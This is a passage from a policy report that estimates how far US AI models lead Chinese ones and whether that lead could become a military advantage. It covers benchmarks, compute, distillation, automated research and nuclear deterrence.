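The choice of tests can change the measured lead by half a year. V4 Pro was about as good as American models released two months earlier on the benchmarks DeepSeek chose for its own technical report, but it was eight months behind on CAISI's. The Decoder suspects that CAISI has a political agenda, which is a reasonable worry about a government agency rating a rival's products. However, CAISI committed to its tests before it saw the results, so it could not have picked the ones on which DeepSeek did badly.

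The release of Moonshot's Kimi K3 in July 2026 prompted the most extreme estimates. Kimi K3 beat every American model in a front-end coding test, and Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) contrasted this with earlier estimates of an American lead of six to 12 months. Chow (2026) wrote in *As US-Chinese AI model gap narrows, what next for Washington?* that the lead had seemingly shrunk "from months to weeks". Ryan Fedasiuk of the American Enterprise Institute, a Washington think tank, called his report "China has caught up in frontier AI", according to Flanders-China's *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3 model reduces AI gap with U.S*.

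Some scores supported the estimate of "weeks". Artificial Analysis ranked Kimi K3 third in the world, behind two American models that had only just come out. But results varied widely between tests. Kimi K3 beat OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on 19 of the 35 benchmarks that Moonshot published, and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 on 12, according to scaling01's *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (2026). *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) found that it was well behind the best American models in cyber tasks. By mid-September it had fallen to ninth on the Artificial Analysis ranking, according to The Korea Times' *As world debates risks of AI, China closes technology gap with US* (2026). It fell because American companies had released several new models in the meantime.

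Developers can also raise a score without making a model more capable in general. Interconnects' *GLM-5.3* says many companies routinely tune models to do well on benchmarks and often buy training data for tests where they are behind. Distillation may have a similar effect if a follower copies the skills that are easiest to copy. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests distillation as one reason for Kimi K3's uneven results.

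Developers can tune their models to public benchmarks, and tests they have never seen partly correct for this. CAISI found that DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 74 per cent on a well-known public benchmark of software engineering, 7 points behind GPT-5.5. On CAISI's own unpublished software engineering benchmark, it scored 44 per cent, 34 points behind. The private test could be harder, but GPT-5.5's score fell only from 81 to 78 per cent, so difficulty alone is unlikely to explain DeepSeek's drop. Z.ai placed GLM-5.2 between Claude Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8, yet on the same private benchmark CAISI found it significantly worse than the older Opus 4.6. American companies also tune their models, so public tests exaggerate China's position only if Chinese companies tune more or gain more from tuning.

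When the best models get nearly everything right, a test can no longer measure the gap between them. DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 96 or 97 per cent on each of CAISI's three mathematics tests, and GPT-5.5 scored between 96 and 100. Under CAISI's formula, GPT-5.5's odds of solving a task are 14 times DeepSeek V4 Pro's. That is a difference of 43 percentage points on a task that DeepSeek V4 Pro solves half the time, but less than 3 points on a task it solves 97 per cent of the time.

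In October 2026, Bloomberg Intelligence reported a 3 per cent gap between DeepSeek and its American rivals. The figure came from a benchmark called LiveBench, on which DeepSeek's V4.1 Flash scored 81.1 and Anthropic's best model scored 83.4, according to Mint's *DeepSeek narrows AI gap with US rivals to just 3%*. DeepSeek's model ranked only sixth. The gap is larger when measured by marks lost, because DeepSeek's model lost about 14 per cent more than Anthropic's. Converting either percentage into months would require knowing when an American model first scored 81.1.

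Evaluators replace tests that have become too easy, which can make scores from different dates incomparable. In August 2026, GLM-5.3 scored 60 on the Artificial Analysis index and Claude Opus 5 scored 63, according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*. By late November, Ahmed reported an American lead of 65 to 47 on the same index. Artificial Analysis had changed its method in between, so the two sets of scores don't show how much of the apparent widening was real.

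Small details of how an evaluator runs a test also affect scores. CAISI used a prompt supplied by Z.ai for the mathematics tests, and GLM-5.2 scored 5 to 10 per cent lower without it.

### Release dates and unreleased models

Almost all these estimates date a model by its public release, which comes after the company has built it. An essay in ChinaTalk, a newsletter on Chinese technology and politics, argued in late 2026 that this understates the American lead. Anthropic and OpenAI often hold back their most capable models for months, while there is some evidence that Chinese companies rush to release theirs. The essay therefore adds two months to the American lead, which would raise Epoch's estimate from seven months to about nine.

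If the leader holds its models back for h₁ months and the follower for h₂, the true lag is the lag between releases plus h₁ − h₂. Outsiders rarely know h₁ or h₂, and the two months in ChinaTalk are the writer's personal estimate. Chinese companies sometimes delay releases too. For example, Z.ai held back the weights of GLM-5.3 for two weeks because of concerns about the model's cyber capabilities.

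The measured lag can differ by months depending on whether it is counted from a model's release or its first publication. Epoch's data list OpenAI's o3 as released in April 2025 but first published on 20 December 2024. Kimi K2 Thinking was seven months behind o3 counting from April, and more than ten counting from December. The longer figure probably overstates the lag, since OpenAI may have improved o3 before releasing it.

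The error could also change suddenly. If American companies began testing each new model for six months longer before release, the lag between releases would soon fall by about six months, even if research on both sides continued at the same pace. China would seem to have caught up, but ChinaTalk's essay argues that the true gap might even widen, because Chinese companies would have fewer new American models to learn from.

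The date a rival should care about depends on who can use the unreleased model and for what. If the American government has access, the military lead starts when the company finishes the model, and perhaps earlier. If the company uses the model only to write code for its next one, the military advantage comes later, but the lead in AI capability may already be growing.

### Whether frontier scores are the right yardstick

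Some critics think all these estimates measure the wrong thing. A *Foreign Policy* article, as summarised by the Azerbaijani news site Minval.az, accepts that Chinese models are a few months behind but argues that Beijing may be pursuing a different goal, which is to use AI throughout the economy. China's "AI Plus" plan, published in August 2025, aims for 70 per cent adoption of AI agents and smart devices by 2027 and 90 per cent by 2030. According to the consultancy IDC, nearly half of Chinese industrial companies had adopted specialised models or agents by mid-2025. China also installed 354,000 industrial robots in a single year, more than the rest of the world combined.

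The same argument applies to armed forces. Suppose A is seven months ahead in models, but its military takes 18 months to put a new model into service while B's takes nine. B's forces will have a given capability 16 months after A's laboratories first reach it, two months before A's forces do, even though A leads in every published estimate.

Qian replies that such arguments confuse frontier capability with other things, and that people often mistake China's ambitions for achievements. The AI Plus targets are an example, since even the *Foreign Policy* article finds it unclear what the percentages refer to. She also doubts that China's other strengths will let it catch up at the frontier. China generates about twice as much electricity as the United States, but this can't make up for a shortage of advanced chips and memory. Of 100 leading AI researchers of Chinese origin who worked at American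 institutions in 2019, 87 still did in 2025.

Her reply is stronger against the claim that China is about to overtake the United States at the frontier than against the claim that adoption matters. IDC's figure describes what companies have already done. The robots also exist already, but the article only predicts that many of them will take instructions from AI models in the near future, so their number is weak evidence about AI today.

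The better measure of a lead depends on what the state wants to do with it. A state looking for vulnerabilities in an enemy's air defence software, as A does in this report's running example, may need only a few copies of the best model, so the lag at the frontier is the right measure. An army that wants to run supply lines or coordinate thousands of drones needs models that its units already use and trust, and last year's system in every unit could be worth more than a better one still in the laboratory.

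## How long a lead lasts, and how forecasters estimate it

The length of a lead can mean two things. The United States might stay seven months ahead of China for ten years, yet have each new capability to itself for only seven months. The shorter period matters to a general who wants to use a new hacking tool before the enemy has one, while the longer period matters to a government that fears losing first place. Most published forecasts are about the shorter period.

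### Extrapolating the measured lag

The simplest forecast is that the lag will not change. Epoch AI's average is seven months, so a capability that American companies release in January should appear in China around August. At Epoch's extremes of four and 14 months, it could arrive anytime from May to the following March, a wide range for planning a military operation.

In August 2026, the Institute for Progress (IFP), an American think tank, used a historical lag of about eight months to estimate that Chinese organisations would be able to deploy a model as capable as Anthropic's Claude Mythos by the end of the year. That gave the United States about four months to prepare for the cyberattacks such a model could make possible.

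A forecaster can also extend a trend in the lag itself. In July 2026 Srinivas Padmanabhuni, an executive at the company AiEnsured, told NDTV that the gap was "collapsing exponentially" from ten months to four and would soon disappear. But an exponential decline never reaches zero, and another fall in the same proportion would leave a gap of 1.6 months. A straight line through the midpoints of the UK AISI estimates that prompted his remark would reach zero in a little over two years. The trend had not continued by November, when Epoch's estimate was back at six to seven months.

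Forecasts that little would change have been more accurate than forecasts that China was about to catch up. Recorded Future (2025), a security company, estimated a lag of three to six months and expected China to remain a close second, though its models might lead at times or in some fields. Kimi K3 later topped a coding leaderboard while trailing overall, much as the company had expected. David Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser, also estimated three to six months in 2025, according to Fox Business' *China closes gap in AI model development*. Anyone who had simply predicted seven months for November 2026 would have been right to within a month, though a little lucky with the date, because the lag rises and falls with each release.

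The measured lag can't grow by more than one month per month. If Chinese companies released nothing better for half a year, it would grow by six months. But it can shrink suddenly when a follower releases a strong model or steals one. A government can therefore expect some warning that its lead is growing, but it might get no warning that the lead is about to end.

Extrapolation works only while the causes of the lag stay the same. In autumn 2026 several of these causes were changing at once, as the US government restricted the renting of chips, American companies blocked distillation, and AI systems took over more AI research. To predict the effects of these changes, a forecaster needs a model of why the follower is behind.

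### Modelling the lead from compute

IFP has also estimated the lead from compute, in work that ChinaTalk calls the best so far on how much China depends on American AI. The leading American companies have about 16 times as much compute as the leading Chinese ones, even counting chips that the Chinese companies rent abroad. Given how capabilities have risen with compute in the past, that advantage alone should produce a lead of about 13 months. IFP estimates that Chinese companies make up about 6.5 of those months through distillation, which leaves a lead of 6.5 months, close to what evaluators measure.

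Sixteen is four doublings. If every doubling of the compute advantage, R, is worth the same amount of time, each is worth 3.25 months and

lead without copying = 3.25 × log₂ R.

Winning back 6.5 months is then equivalent to two doublings, or four times as much compute. 80,000 Hours likewise says that distillation is like giving Chinese companies four times as many chips.

Published values of R differ by a factor of three, so the formula gives very different leads. IFP's own report of August 2026 gives a tenfold advantage. A Federal Reserve analysis cited by Just Security, a journal on law and security, found that the United States had 74 per cent of the world's high-end AI compute in 2025 and China 14 per cent, a ratio of just over five. AI Futures Project's *Why America Wins* uses a ratio of five.

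| Source of the ratio | American advantage in compute | Implied lead without copying |
|---|---|---|
| AI Futures Project | 5 times | 8 months |
| Just Security, on the Federal Reserve | 5.3 times | 8 months |
| IFP, August 2026 | 10 times | 11 months |
| ChinaTalk, on IFP | 16 times | 13 months |

If the true ratio were five, compute alone would explain nearly all of the measured lag, so distillation could have shortened the lag only a little. The estimate of 6.5 months therefore depends on the high ratio. IFP's figures from August don't fit the formula either. They put the lead at eight months and say it would grow by about seven, to 15, if the United States stopped distillation. For a tenfold advantage, the formula gives only 11. The seven-month figure comes from an unnamed source in the American AI industry, which would benefit from government help against distillation.

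The low ratios compare whole countries, but a company trains its models on its own chips. AI Futures Project estimated that Google had about 15 per cent of the world's advanced compute and DeepSeek barely 1 per cent. Under the formula, this fifteenfold advantage gives Google a lead of about 13 months. If China pooled its chips in one national project with 10 per cent of the world's compute, Google's advantage would fall to 1.5 times and its lead to about two months. A government could therefore shorten a lead without obtaining new chips. In AI Futures Project's scenario, China begins pooling its chips in 2026. In reality, China's best models still came from several competing companies in late 2026.

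If the ratio R stays constant, the lead in months does too, so this method gives no end date unless R changes. *Adversarial Distillation* (2026), from CNAS, another Washington think tank, describes China's compute deficit as large and growing. If R doubled every two years, the lead before copying would grow by about a month and a half each year.

American chips already make R much smaller than it would otherwise be. IFP estimates that the United States and its allies produce 50 to 100 times as much compute as China but have access to only ten times as much. 80,000 Hours expects American chips to supply two-thirds of China's AI compute by the end of 2027. Some of these chips are bought legally, including over a million graphics cards made for gaming and design, and others are smuggled. One smuggling network moved or tried to move at least $160 million worth. US officials have asserted that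 DeepSeek trained V4 on smuggled chips, according to CFR's *DeepSeek V4 Signals a New Phase in the U.S.-China AI Rivalry*.

Renting is the largest channel. In 2025, four engineers flew from Beijing to Malaysia with suitcases full of hard drives, planning to train a model on rented servers and take it home. The White House says that Moonshot trained Kimi K3 on advanced Nvidia chips in Thailand. If China lost all its American chips, R would triple and the lead would grow by about five months. A government can quickly cut off access to rented chips, but chips already in China will stay there. According to Ahmed, Z.ai reportedly postponed its releases after Washington tightened its rules on renting.

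### What followers gain by copying

Distillation has become more valuable because American companies now spend more than half of their compute on reinforcement learning and related techniques, in which a model tries many solutions to a problem and learns from the ones that work. The share was about a twentieth in early 2024, according to Hindustan Times' *China increasingly depends on copying American AI*. A follower can train on the finished solutions without spending compute on the failed attempts. In one DeepSeek experiment, a small model's score on a mathematics test rose from 14.6 to 45.8 per cent after training on 800,000 examples from DeepSeek's most powerful model.

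Anthropic's reports suggest that Chinese companies do this on a very large scale. Early in 2026, Anthropic described three companies that had used more than 24,000 accounts to collect over 16 million exchanges with its models, as Toner (2026) noted in testimony to the US Senate. In September it reported that five companies had collected more than 180 million messages in five months. These numbers don't measure how many months the data saved the companies.

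Estimates of the time saved vary. Saif Khan of the Centre for Technology & Statecraft thinks the gap could almost double without distillation, which agrees with IFP. Beren (2026), in *Distillation Aint What It Used To Be*, disagrees. He accepts that data from frontier models gives a follower an efficient start in training its own model to reason, but he doesn't think it is the main source of Chinese progress or that losing it would hold Chinese companies back much. He argues that Western companies do something similar when they pay people to produce training data. Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?* adds that the value of distillation changes over time. Early in 2026 Claude was an unusually good source of training data for agentic work (long tasks in which a model uses tools), but a few months later a follower would have more models to choose from.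 An estimate calibrated on R1, which DeepSeek released in January 2025, may therefore be out of date.

Followers also learn from published and leaked methods. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* reports that a small academic team came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's system for predicting protein structures, within seven months of its release. It also suggests that a breakthrough can help rivals merely by proving that something is possible, as when several laboratories built reasoning models soon after OpenAI's first. Methods also spread when researchers gossip and change jobs. Sellers of training data often charge the first buyers a premium, then sell the same data more widely and cheaply some months later.

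ChinaTalk calls these gains "drafting", after cyclists who save energy by riding behind a leader, and estimates that they are worth somewhat more than 6.5 months in total. It also argues from unreleased models that the true lead is nine months. Together these estimates would put the lead without drafting at over 15 months, but IFP's compute model gives 13. Either the American advantage is larger than compute alone implies, or drafting is worth less than ChinaTalk estimates.

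Stealing a model's weights (its trained parameters) could erase a lead in capability at once. IFP says that well-resourced states can already steal weights and that AI companies can't reliably stop them. A thief would still need chips to run the model. If B stole A's best model but had a tenth of A's compute, it could run only about a tenth as many copies. That may be enough to break into an air defence network but not enough to keep up with A in research.

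In 2026 the companies made distillation harder. Anthropic and OpenAI now hide their models' full reasoning and try to detect people who are extracting it. Anthropic also charges for requests its models refuse as suspected distillation. Early evidence suggests its measures have cut the data distillers collect by 90 to 99 per cent, though they may cost Anthropic 5 to 7 per cent of revenue. OpenAI says testers now recover hidden reasoning less than 1 per cent of the time, down from 54 per cent.

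Anthropic itself expects attackers to find ways around this. ChinaTalk describes Chinese resellers of access to Claude, some of whom also sell their customers' conversations as training data. Researchers have also trained a model to reconstruct plausible reasoning from a question, an answer and a short summary. Coding is especially hard to protect because customers have to see which files a model edits and which tests it runs. A follower can copy those actions and check whether the code works. Coding, the skill that matters most for automating AI research, may therefore be among the easiest to copy.

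Even if the measures worked perfectly, the lag would take time to grow, because Chinese companies would keep everything they had already learned. Even if they made no new progress at all, it would take about six months for their lag to grow from seven months to 13, so a measurement from November 2026 can't settle whether IFP's estimate is right.

### How automated AI research could change the lead

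Automated research could widen a lead, which can be measured in months of progress at today's pace. Suppose A is seven months ahead of B, and automated research doubles A's speed for a year while B continues at today's pace. A makes 24 months of progress and B makes 12, so the lead grows to 19 months. If A then stops and B runs at double speed, B catches up in 9.5 months.

Published figures would understate this lead. At the end of the year, B has reached the level A had 9.5 months earlier, so an evaluator would report a lag of 9.5 months. But A has progressed twice as fast as B since then, so B would need 19 months at its own pace to reach A's present level.

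Whether A keeps accelerating depends on how quickly new ideas become harder to find. Let r be the number of times AI software doubles in capability when the total research effort spent on it doubles. If AI systems do all the research, at a speed proportional to their capability, each doubling takes 2^(1/r − 1) times as long as the one before. Doublings therefore get faster if r is above 1 and slower if r is below 1.

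Suppose the first doubling takes six months, and B follows the same path as A seven months later. When B starts, A's software is about 2.2 times as capable as B's. If r is 2, each doubling takes 71 per cent as long as the last. A's software is then more than four times as capable as B's 14 months after A starts, and about nine times as capable after 17 months, although B is still seven months behind. If r is 0.7, each doubling takes longer than the last, and A's advantage falls to about 1.8 times after 14 months. Even a forecaster who knew the lag exactly would need to know r to predict A's advantage, and nobody can measure r well before the process has begun.

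The evidence that AI progress has begun to accelerate is mixed. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) wrote that AI had been advancing "drastically faster" since roughly the summer, mainly because of its growing ability to build the next generation. IFP reports that Anthropic's own benchmarking put its Mythos models on a new, higher trend, but that Epoch AI's independent index showed no recent acceleration as of August 2026. Both could be true if the companies had not yet released their best systems. Leaders at OpenAI and Anthropic have estimated that full automation could arrive by 2028, while a simple METR forecast has AI doing more than 99 per cent of AI research tasks by 2032. These dates don't show how much automation would widen a lead.

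IFP thinks even full automation of AI research might only keep progress on its present trend. Researchers have already used much of the easy data, and skills that models learn on problems with checkable answers, such as mathematics, may not transfer to messier work. Automated researchers would also need chips to run their experiments. A shortage of chips would slow everyone, but it would slow the side with the fewest chips most, so it could limit an acceleration while making the lead last longer.

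Secrecy has a similar effect. If A keeps its best system for internal research, B can't distil it. But B could still steal the system and use it to automate its own research, and IFP expects foreign governments to make such theft a priority. IAPS notes that if B could still steal models well into the acceleration, a large lead might never appear. A forecast of the lead would then depend more on A's security than on its research.

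### Earlier technologies and expert judgement

Forecasters who distrust these models can look at how long rivals took to match earlier technologies. The philosopher Nick Bostrom compiled a table of examples in *Superintelligence* (2014). The Soviet Union tested an atomic bomb 49 months after the United States. The United States followed the Soviet Union by four months in launching a satellite and by ten months in putting a person into orbit.

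The estimated length of a lead depends on how the capability is defined. The United States tested a thermonuclear device in November 1952. Nine months later, the Soviet Union tested a bomb that got part of its energy from fusion, but it didn't test a true two-stage weapon until November 1955. The American lead in hydrogen bombs was therefore either nine months or three years, depending on which Soviet test counts. Estimates of "AGI" lags will also depend on the definition used.

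The leads in these cases ranged from four months to about four years, which is consistent with almost any forecast for AI. The cases also come from very few races, all between the same two countries. Each date marks a single event, whereas AI companies improve their models every few months and sell access to them. The Soviet Union had spies in the American bomb project, but they had no equivalent to sending an AI model 180 million questions. The history is perhaps most useful for guarding against overconfidence, because it includes both a lead of several years and one of only months.

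Experts can consider factors that models omit, such as whether a government is about to change its export rules. But the estimates that reach the public often come from people with a stake in the answer. Jensen Huang, whose company Nvidia wants to sell chips to China, has said that China is "nanoseconds behind". Sacks, who opposed slowing American AI down, has also put the lead at six to nine months and concluded that "every month counts".

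A panel or forecasting platform can reduce such biases by combining many forecasts and scoring them afterwards. This requires a question with a clear answer, such as how many months the best Chinese model will trail on Epoch's index, on average, during 2027. But combining forecasts doesn't remove an error that all the forecasters share. If they all start from the same seven-month average and the same public release dates, they will all miss a model that a developer has kept secret.

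### Whether slowing down would lose the lead

Amodei wants companies to improve AI more slowly so that safety work can keep up, but he thinks the American lead over China limits how much they can slow down. In a passage that Qian quotes, he writes that if the United States slows down by more than its lead, Chinese projects that haven't slowed "will pull ahead". In an earlier interview with ChinaTalk, he called the argument that China would jump ahead if America slowed down "absolutely correct".

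He is right, by simple arithmetic, if the follower's speed doesn't depend on the leader's. Suppose A is seven months ahead and runs at half speed for six months. A makes three months of progress and B makes six, so the lead falls to four months. A would lose the whole lead in 14 months at half speed, or in seven if it stopped completely. Amodei believes that "an extra year or two" before AI reaches critical levels could greatly reduce the risks if companies used the time well. On this calculation, A can't gain even one extra year without falling behind unless it first lengthens its lead or persuades B to slow down too.

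Amodei supports tighter chip controls and measures against theft and distillation, as well as an attempt to coordinate with China. Anthropic has argued that closing the loopholes in chip controls and stopping distillation might produce a lead of 12 to 24 months by 2028, and IFP thinks the best case is more than two years. Anthropic would gain commercially from some of these policies, but the forecasts can still be right. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published in November, Amodei called a complete pause "infeasible and undesirable" and proposed speed limits to prevent fully automated self-improvement.

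ChinaTalk argues that China would slow down too, because much of its progress comes from following the United States. If B copies everything from A, B also makes only three months of progress in those six months, and the lead stays at seven months. The truth is probably somewhere in between. Suppose B would be 14 months behind without copying, and copying always halves the gap. After A spends six months at half speed, B's own research would have cut the gap to 11 months, and copying would reduce that to 5.5. If A stopped completely, B would need 14 months to catch up instead of seven.

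Under the same assumption, blocking distillation wouldn't give A any more time before B caught up. With copying, B starts seven months behind and gains half a month for each month that A stands still, so it needs 14 months to catch up. Without copying, B eventually falls 14 months behind but gains a full month for each month that A stands still, so it also needs 14 months. A would have a larger lead in the meantime, which could matter a great deal in a crisis. But how long A can stop depends on the lead it would have if B couldn't copy it, which is longer than the lead in the published figures.

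B might slow down less than this assumes. It could keep learning for months from models A had already released, and its researchers, no longer able to copy, may try ideas they had neglected. If Beren is right that distillation matters little, the result would be close to Amodei's.

How the United States slows down also affects how much of its lead it loses. If it gave up half of its compute for AI development, the formula above implies that its lead without copying would fall by only 3.25 months, from 13 to 9.75. ChinaTalk argues more generally that because each step in capability takes multiplicatively more compute, companies lose less ground than one might expect. It concludes that limits on compute or on automated research would eliminate a substantial part of the lead but probably not all of it. A fixed cap would shorten the lead more than a single cut, because China's compute would keep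 growing. If China's compute doubled every year, the United States would lose another 3.25 months of its lead each year.

Longer testing before release might shorten the American lead the least, because it would also deprive Chinese companies of new models to copy. American companies would lose some revenue, though ChinaTalk doubts that all of it would go to Chinese competitors. Longer testing would not address Amodei's worry about AI that improves itself, since the companies could still use the unreleased models in their own research.

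Published figures would be a poor guide to how a slowdown was affecting the lead. If A ran at half speed for six months and B didn't slow at all, the true lead would fall from seven months of progress to four, but the measured lag would still be seven months, because B would be passing A's old results at the usual rate. If both ran at half speed, the true lead would stay at seven months of progress while the measured lag rose to ten months. In the first case, a government could see the unchanged lag and conclude that slowing down was safe while it was losing its lead.

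Qian doubts that a longer lead would make Americans willing to slow down, because nobody she asked in Washington could say how long the lead would have to be. She warns that "get ahead first" could become a permanent argument against regulating the speed of AI. One way to get further ahead is to automate AI research faster, which is what Amodei most wants to slow.

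## When a lead in AI models becomes a military advantage

A better AI model gives a state no military advantage until its armed forces have obtained it, connected it to their weapons and intelligence systems, built any new equipment it requires and trained people to use it. These delays don't necessarily shorten the lead. Suppose state A finishes its model in January and needs six months to prepare it for military use, while state B finishes an equally good model in September and also needs six months. A's forces can use their model from July and B's from the following March, so A still leads by eight months.

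But B can also end A's advantage without matching the model. If B learns in April what A's model can do, and needs seven months to repair its air defence software and disconnect the most exposed parts, A's advantage is gone by November. In general,

A's window = min(L + D_B, n + c) − D_A,

where L is A's lead in months, D_A and D_B are the times each side needs to turn a model into usable force, n is when B notices the threat and c is how long B takes to counter it, with everything counted from the day A finishes the model. Here the window is min(8 + 6, 3 + 7) − 6, or four months. If A's military needed ten months instead of six, there would be no window at all, even though A would still lead in every published comparison of models.

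### From a model to a weapon

Getting access to the model may be the quickest step. Companies own the best American models, but the US government could use one before the public can. *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence* (Pimpale, 2026) adds that a defence contractor needs a security clearance for each engineer, while an AI has to be cleared only once.

Integration takes longer. *Superintelligence Strategy* recommends that armed forces use AI in cyberattacks and in command and control, where commanders must make quick decisions from huge amounts of data. It also warns that human oversight could shrink to an officer clicking "accept, accept, accept". To avoid this, an army has to test the system and rewrite its procedures. Skipping the tests saves time, but the army may then field a system with serious faults. Alex Weisiger, a political scientist writing for Perry World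 House, sees a significant risk that a newly deployed military AGI would have blind spots that an enemy could exploit.

If the new weapon is a physical object, production probably takes longest. In a chapter for Perry World House, Fearon imagines an AGI with a brilliant plan for drone swarms. Someone would still have to build the factories and settle many small questions of design and policy on which parts of the organisation disagree. Weisiger points out that production still matters once the fighting starts, because no system survives long on a modern battlefield and the army has to keep replacing it.

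AI could shorten the training step. Autonomous aircraft don't need pilots, so an air force could store them for years like missiles and test them occasionally. Commanders would still have to learn what they can trust the aircraft to do.

A lead of a few months is therefore most likely to survive where the new capability needs little hardware, such as finding flaws in software or analysing intelligence that a state already collects. Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment said in an interview with 80,000 Hours that the United States probably has more satellite images and intercepted signals than its analysts can process. If a new model could suddenly make sense of them, a rival might not know that anything had changed. In the formula above, n would be large and A's window would stay open longer.

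### Quality, numbers and deception

RAND's *How Artificial Intelligence Could Reshape Four Essential Competitions in Future Warfare* (Burdette, 2026) gives reasons to doubt that the side with the most capable AI will win. It examines quantity versus quality, hiding versus finding, centralised versus decentralised command, and attack versus defence in cyberspace.

The researchers address the first of these with Lanchester's square law, a model of attrition from the time of the First World War. In this model, a force's fighting strength is the quality of each unit multiplied by the square of the number of units. ScienceBlog's *The Next War Will Be Won by Whoever Has the Most Expendable Robots* describes a battle between 300 autonomous jets and 950 cheaper drones, with each jet nine times as lethal as a drone. The jets' strength is 9 × 300² = 810,000 and the drones' is 950² = 902,500, so the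 drones win with about 300 left.

The drone force could also cost less. The report estimates that a crewed Chinese J-20 costs 4.7 times as much as a robotic fighter. At that ratio, 950 drones would cost about two-thirds as much as 300 jets.

The same law shows how B could make up for worse models with more drones. If A's AI doubles the lethality of each of its drones, B needs only 41 per cent more drones to match A. Three times the numbers would cancel even a ninefold advantage, which the first German jet fighter had over the American P-51D in 1945. The RAND researchers suggest that nine to one is about the largest advantage any side can expect against a sophisticated enemy. The law overstates the value of numbers, because it assumes that every aircraft can fire at every enemy aircraft. B also needs to have built the extra drones before the war, which it may not manage by the autumn if it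 discovers A's lead in the spring.

AI may help armies hide forces as much as it helps them find them. The report describes "fog of war machines", software that would direct decoys, produce fake radio traffic and time troop movements for the gaps between satellite passes. Combining data from many sensors into one picture is also NP-hard, meaning that no known method is guaranteed to solve every large case in a reasonable time. A general can often act on an approximate answer, but this limit matters more when a single missed target would be a disaster.

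The researchers expect local commanders to keep much of their freedom to make decisions, because units at the front will still know things that headquarters doesn't. They conclude that the advantage might go to whichever side best manages the transition to AI. If so, how fast each army reorganises would be a better guide to the military balance than the gap between the two countries' best models.

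### The case for a decisive advantage

Aschenbrenner expects a lead in superintelligence to overwhelm all of these obstacles. *Situational Awareness* (2024) illustrates this with the Gulf War of 1991. Iraq had the world's fourth-largest army and plenty of time to dig in, but the American-led coalition, which Aschenbrenner credits with a technological lead of 20 to 30 years, destroyed that army in a 100-hour ground war. The coalition lost 292 people and 31 tanks, while Iraq lost between 20,000 and 50,000 people and over 3,000 tanks. The coalition had guided munitions, early stealth aircraft and tank sights that worked at night and in dust storms, none of which was miraculous.

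He argues that billions of automated scientists could fit a century of military progress into less than a decade, so a lead of one to three years could be as decisive as the coalition's was. If a century of progress took ten years, each year of lead would equal ten years of military technology, and a lead of two or three years would give an advantage like the coalition's in the Gulf War. But the present American lead of about seven months would equal only six years of technology. For seven months to equal 20 years, military technology would have to advance at 34 times its historical pace.

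His claim that even a lead of months could be decisive depends on weapons that require less construction, such as cyberattacks that could shut down an enemy's armed forces and small drone swarms that threaten its leaders.

Both sides in the Gulf War fought with equipment they already had. The coalition's tanks were in the desert and their crews knew how to use them. An AI that invents 20 years' worth of better tanks in a few months has only produced designs, and the advantage on the battlefield grows only as fast as factories can build the tanks. Aschenbrenner answers that robots will build the factories too. That may be right in the long run, but it means that another technology has to arrive before the lead ends.

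IAPS describes a slower route to a decisive strategic advantage, in which one side extends its lead through automated research, uses that lead to interfere with its rivals' AI programmes, and builds an economic, then an industrial and finally a military advantage. IAPS stresses that reaching superintelligence first would not be decisive in itself. If the United States got there a week before China, little would change, and China would probably be safe if it always stayed close behind.

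IAPS also distinguishes a decisive advantage, which makes a state almost sure to get what it wants, from an overwhelming one, which lets it do so with negligible losses. The difference matters because a leader that was almost sure to win might still prefer not to fight if it expected to lose a few cities.

### Finding and destroying nuclear weapons

Iraq had no nuclear weapons. Fearon argues that it is dangerous to invade a state that can destroy some of the attacker's cities, whatever the attacker's AI can do on the battlefield. He compares war before nuclear weapons to a wrestling match, which the stronger side wins, and a crisis between nuclear powers to an auction, in which each side bids by accepting more risk of nuclear war. The side that cares more about the outcome may win the auction even if it is weaker. The United States and South Korea together have about a thousand times North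 Korea's economic output, as Winter-Levy notes, but have had little success coercing it.

A leader could escape the auction only by removing its rival's second-strike capability, the ability to retaliate with nuclear weapons after a first strike. Nikita Lalwani, a former White House official who joined Winter-Levy in the 80,000 Hours interview, listed three ways to do this. A state could destroy all of its rival's nuclear weapons at once, cut the communications needed to launch them, or shoot down whatever the rival launched.

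Submarines are the hardest weapons to find. Radar doesn't work through seawater, the oceans are full of noise, and modern submarines are so quiet that they sometimes collide with each other. AI might make them easier to find by combining faint signals from sonar, magnetic detectors, satellites and underwater drones. A country trying to hide its submarines could respond by jamming the sensors or playing recordings of a submarine through an underwater loudspeaker. Fearon reports a colleague's suggestion that if submarines could no longer hide in the oceans, the nuclear powers could move them into Lake Superior, Lake Baikal or Lake Qinghai, out of reach of anti-submarine forces.

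AI looks more promising for finding the lorries that carry Russian and Chinese missiles. This largely means recognising patterns in images, and China has paraded its launchers through Beijing, so there are plenty of pictures to train on. But Lalwani says a defender can hang netting over roads and build dummy vehicles, and Winter-Levy adds that it can drive the real ones faster. None of this requires advanced AI, so a country far behind in AI could still protect its launchers.

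Missile defence has to track perhaps hundreds of missiles travelling at 20 times the speed of sound and destroy them in under half an hour. Winter-Levy estimates that a system that might stop North Korea's missiles would cost around $3.5 trillion over 20 years, and says it would definitely not stop Russia's. Decoys are usually cheaper than the interceptors they use up. Even a perfect missile defence wouldn't stop bombs delivered another way, such as by Russia's nuclear-powered torpedo or in a smuggler's lorry.

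Winter-Levy considers a cyberattack on command systems the most plausible way for AI to make a difference, and also the hardest to assess. Such an attack might delay retaliation while other forces hunted for the missiles. But an attacker can't test its software on the real target, because the test could look like the beginning of a war. Some states have also prepared for the loss of their leaders. British submarines carry a letter from the prime minister that may instruct the commander to retaliate, and the Soviet Union built a system designed to launch missiles automatically if the leadership appeared to have been destroyed.

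### Why 95 per cent is not enough

Rodriguez, who conducted the interview, summarises her guests' view that even a first strike that was 95 per cent effective would leave the geopolitical stakes unchanged. Suppose B has 600 nuclear warheads. A strike that destroys 95 per cent of them leaves 30, and if A's missile defences stop half of those, 15 still reach A. Winter-Levy says that one submarine can carry as many as 200 warheads, so a strike that missed only one submarine could leave far more than 30.

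Suppose B keeps its weapons in 100 separate places, and A has the same, independent chance of success at each. A's chance of destroying all the weapons is much smaller than its chance of destroying those at any given place.

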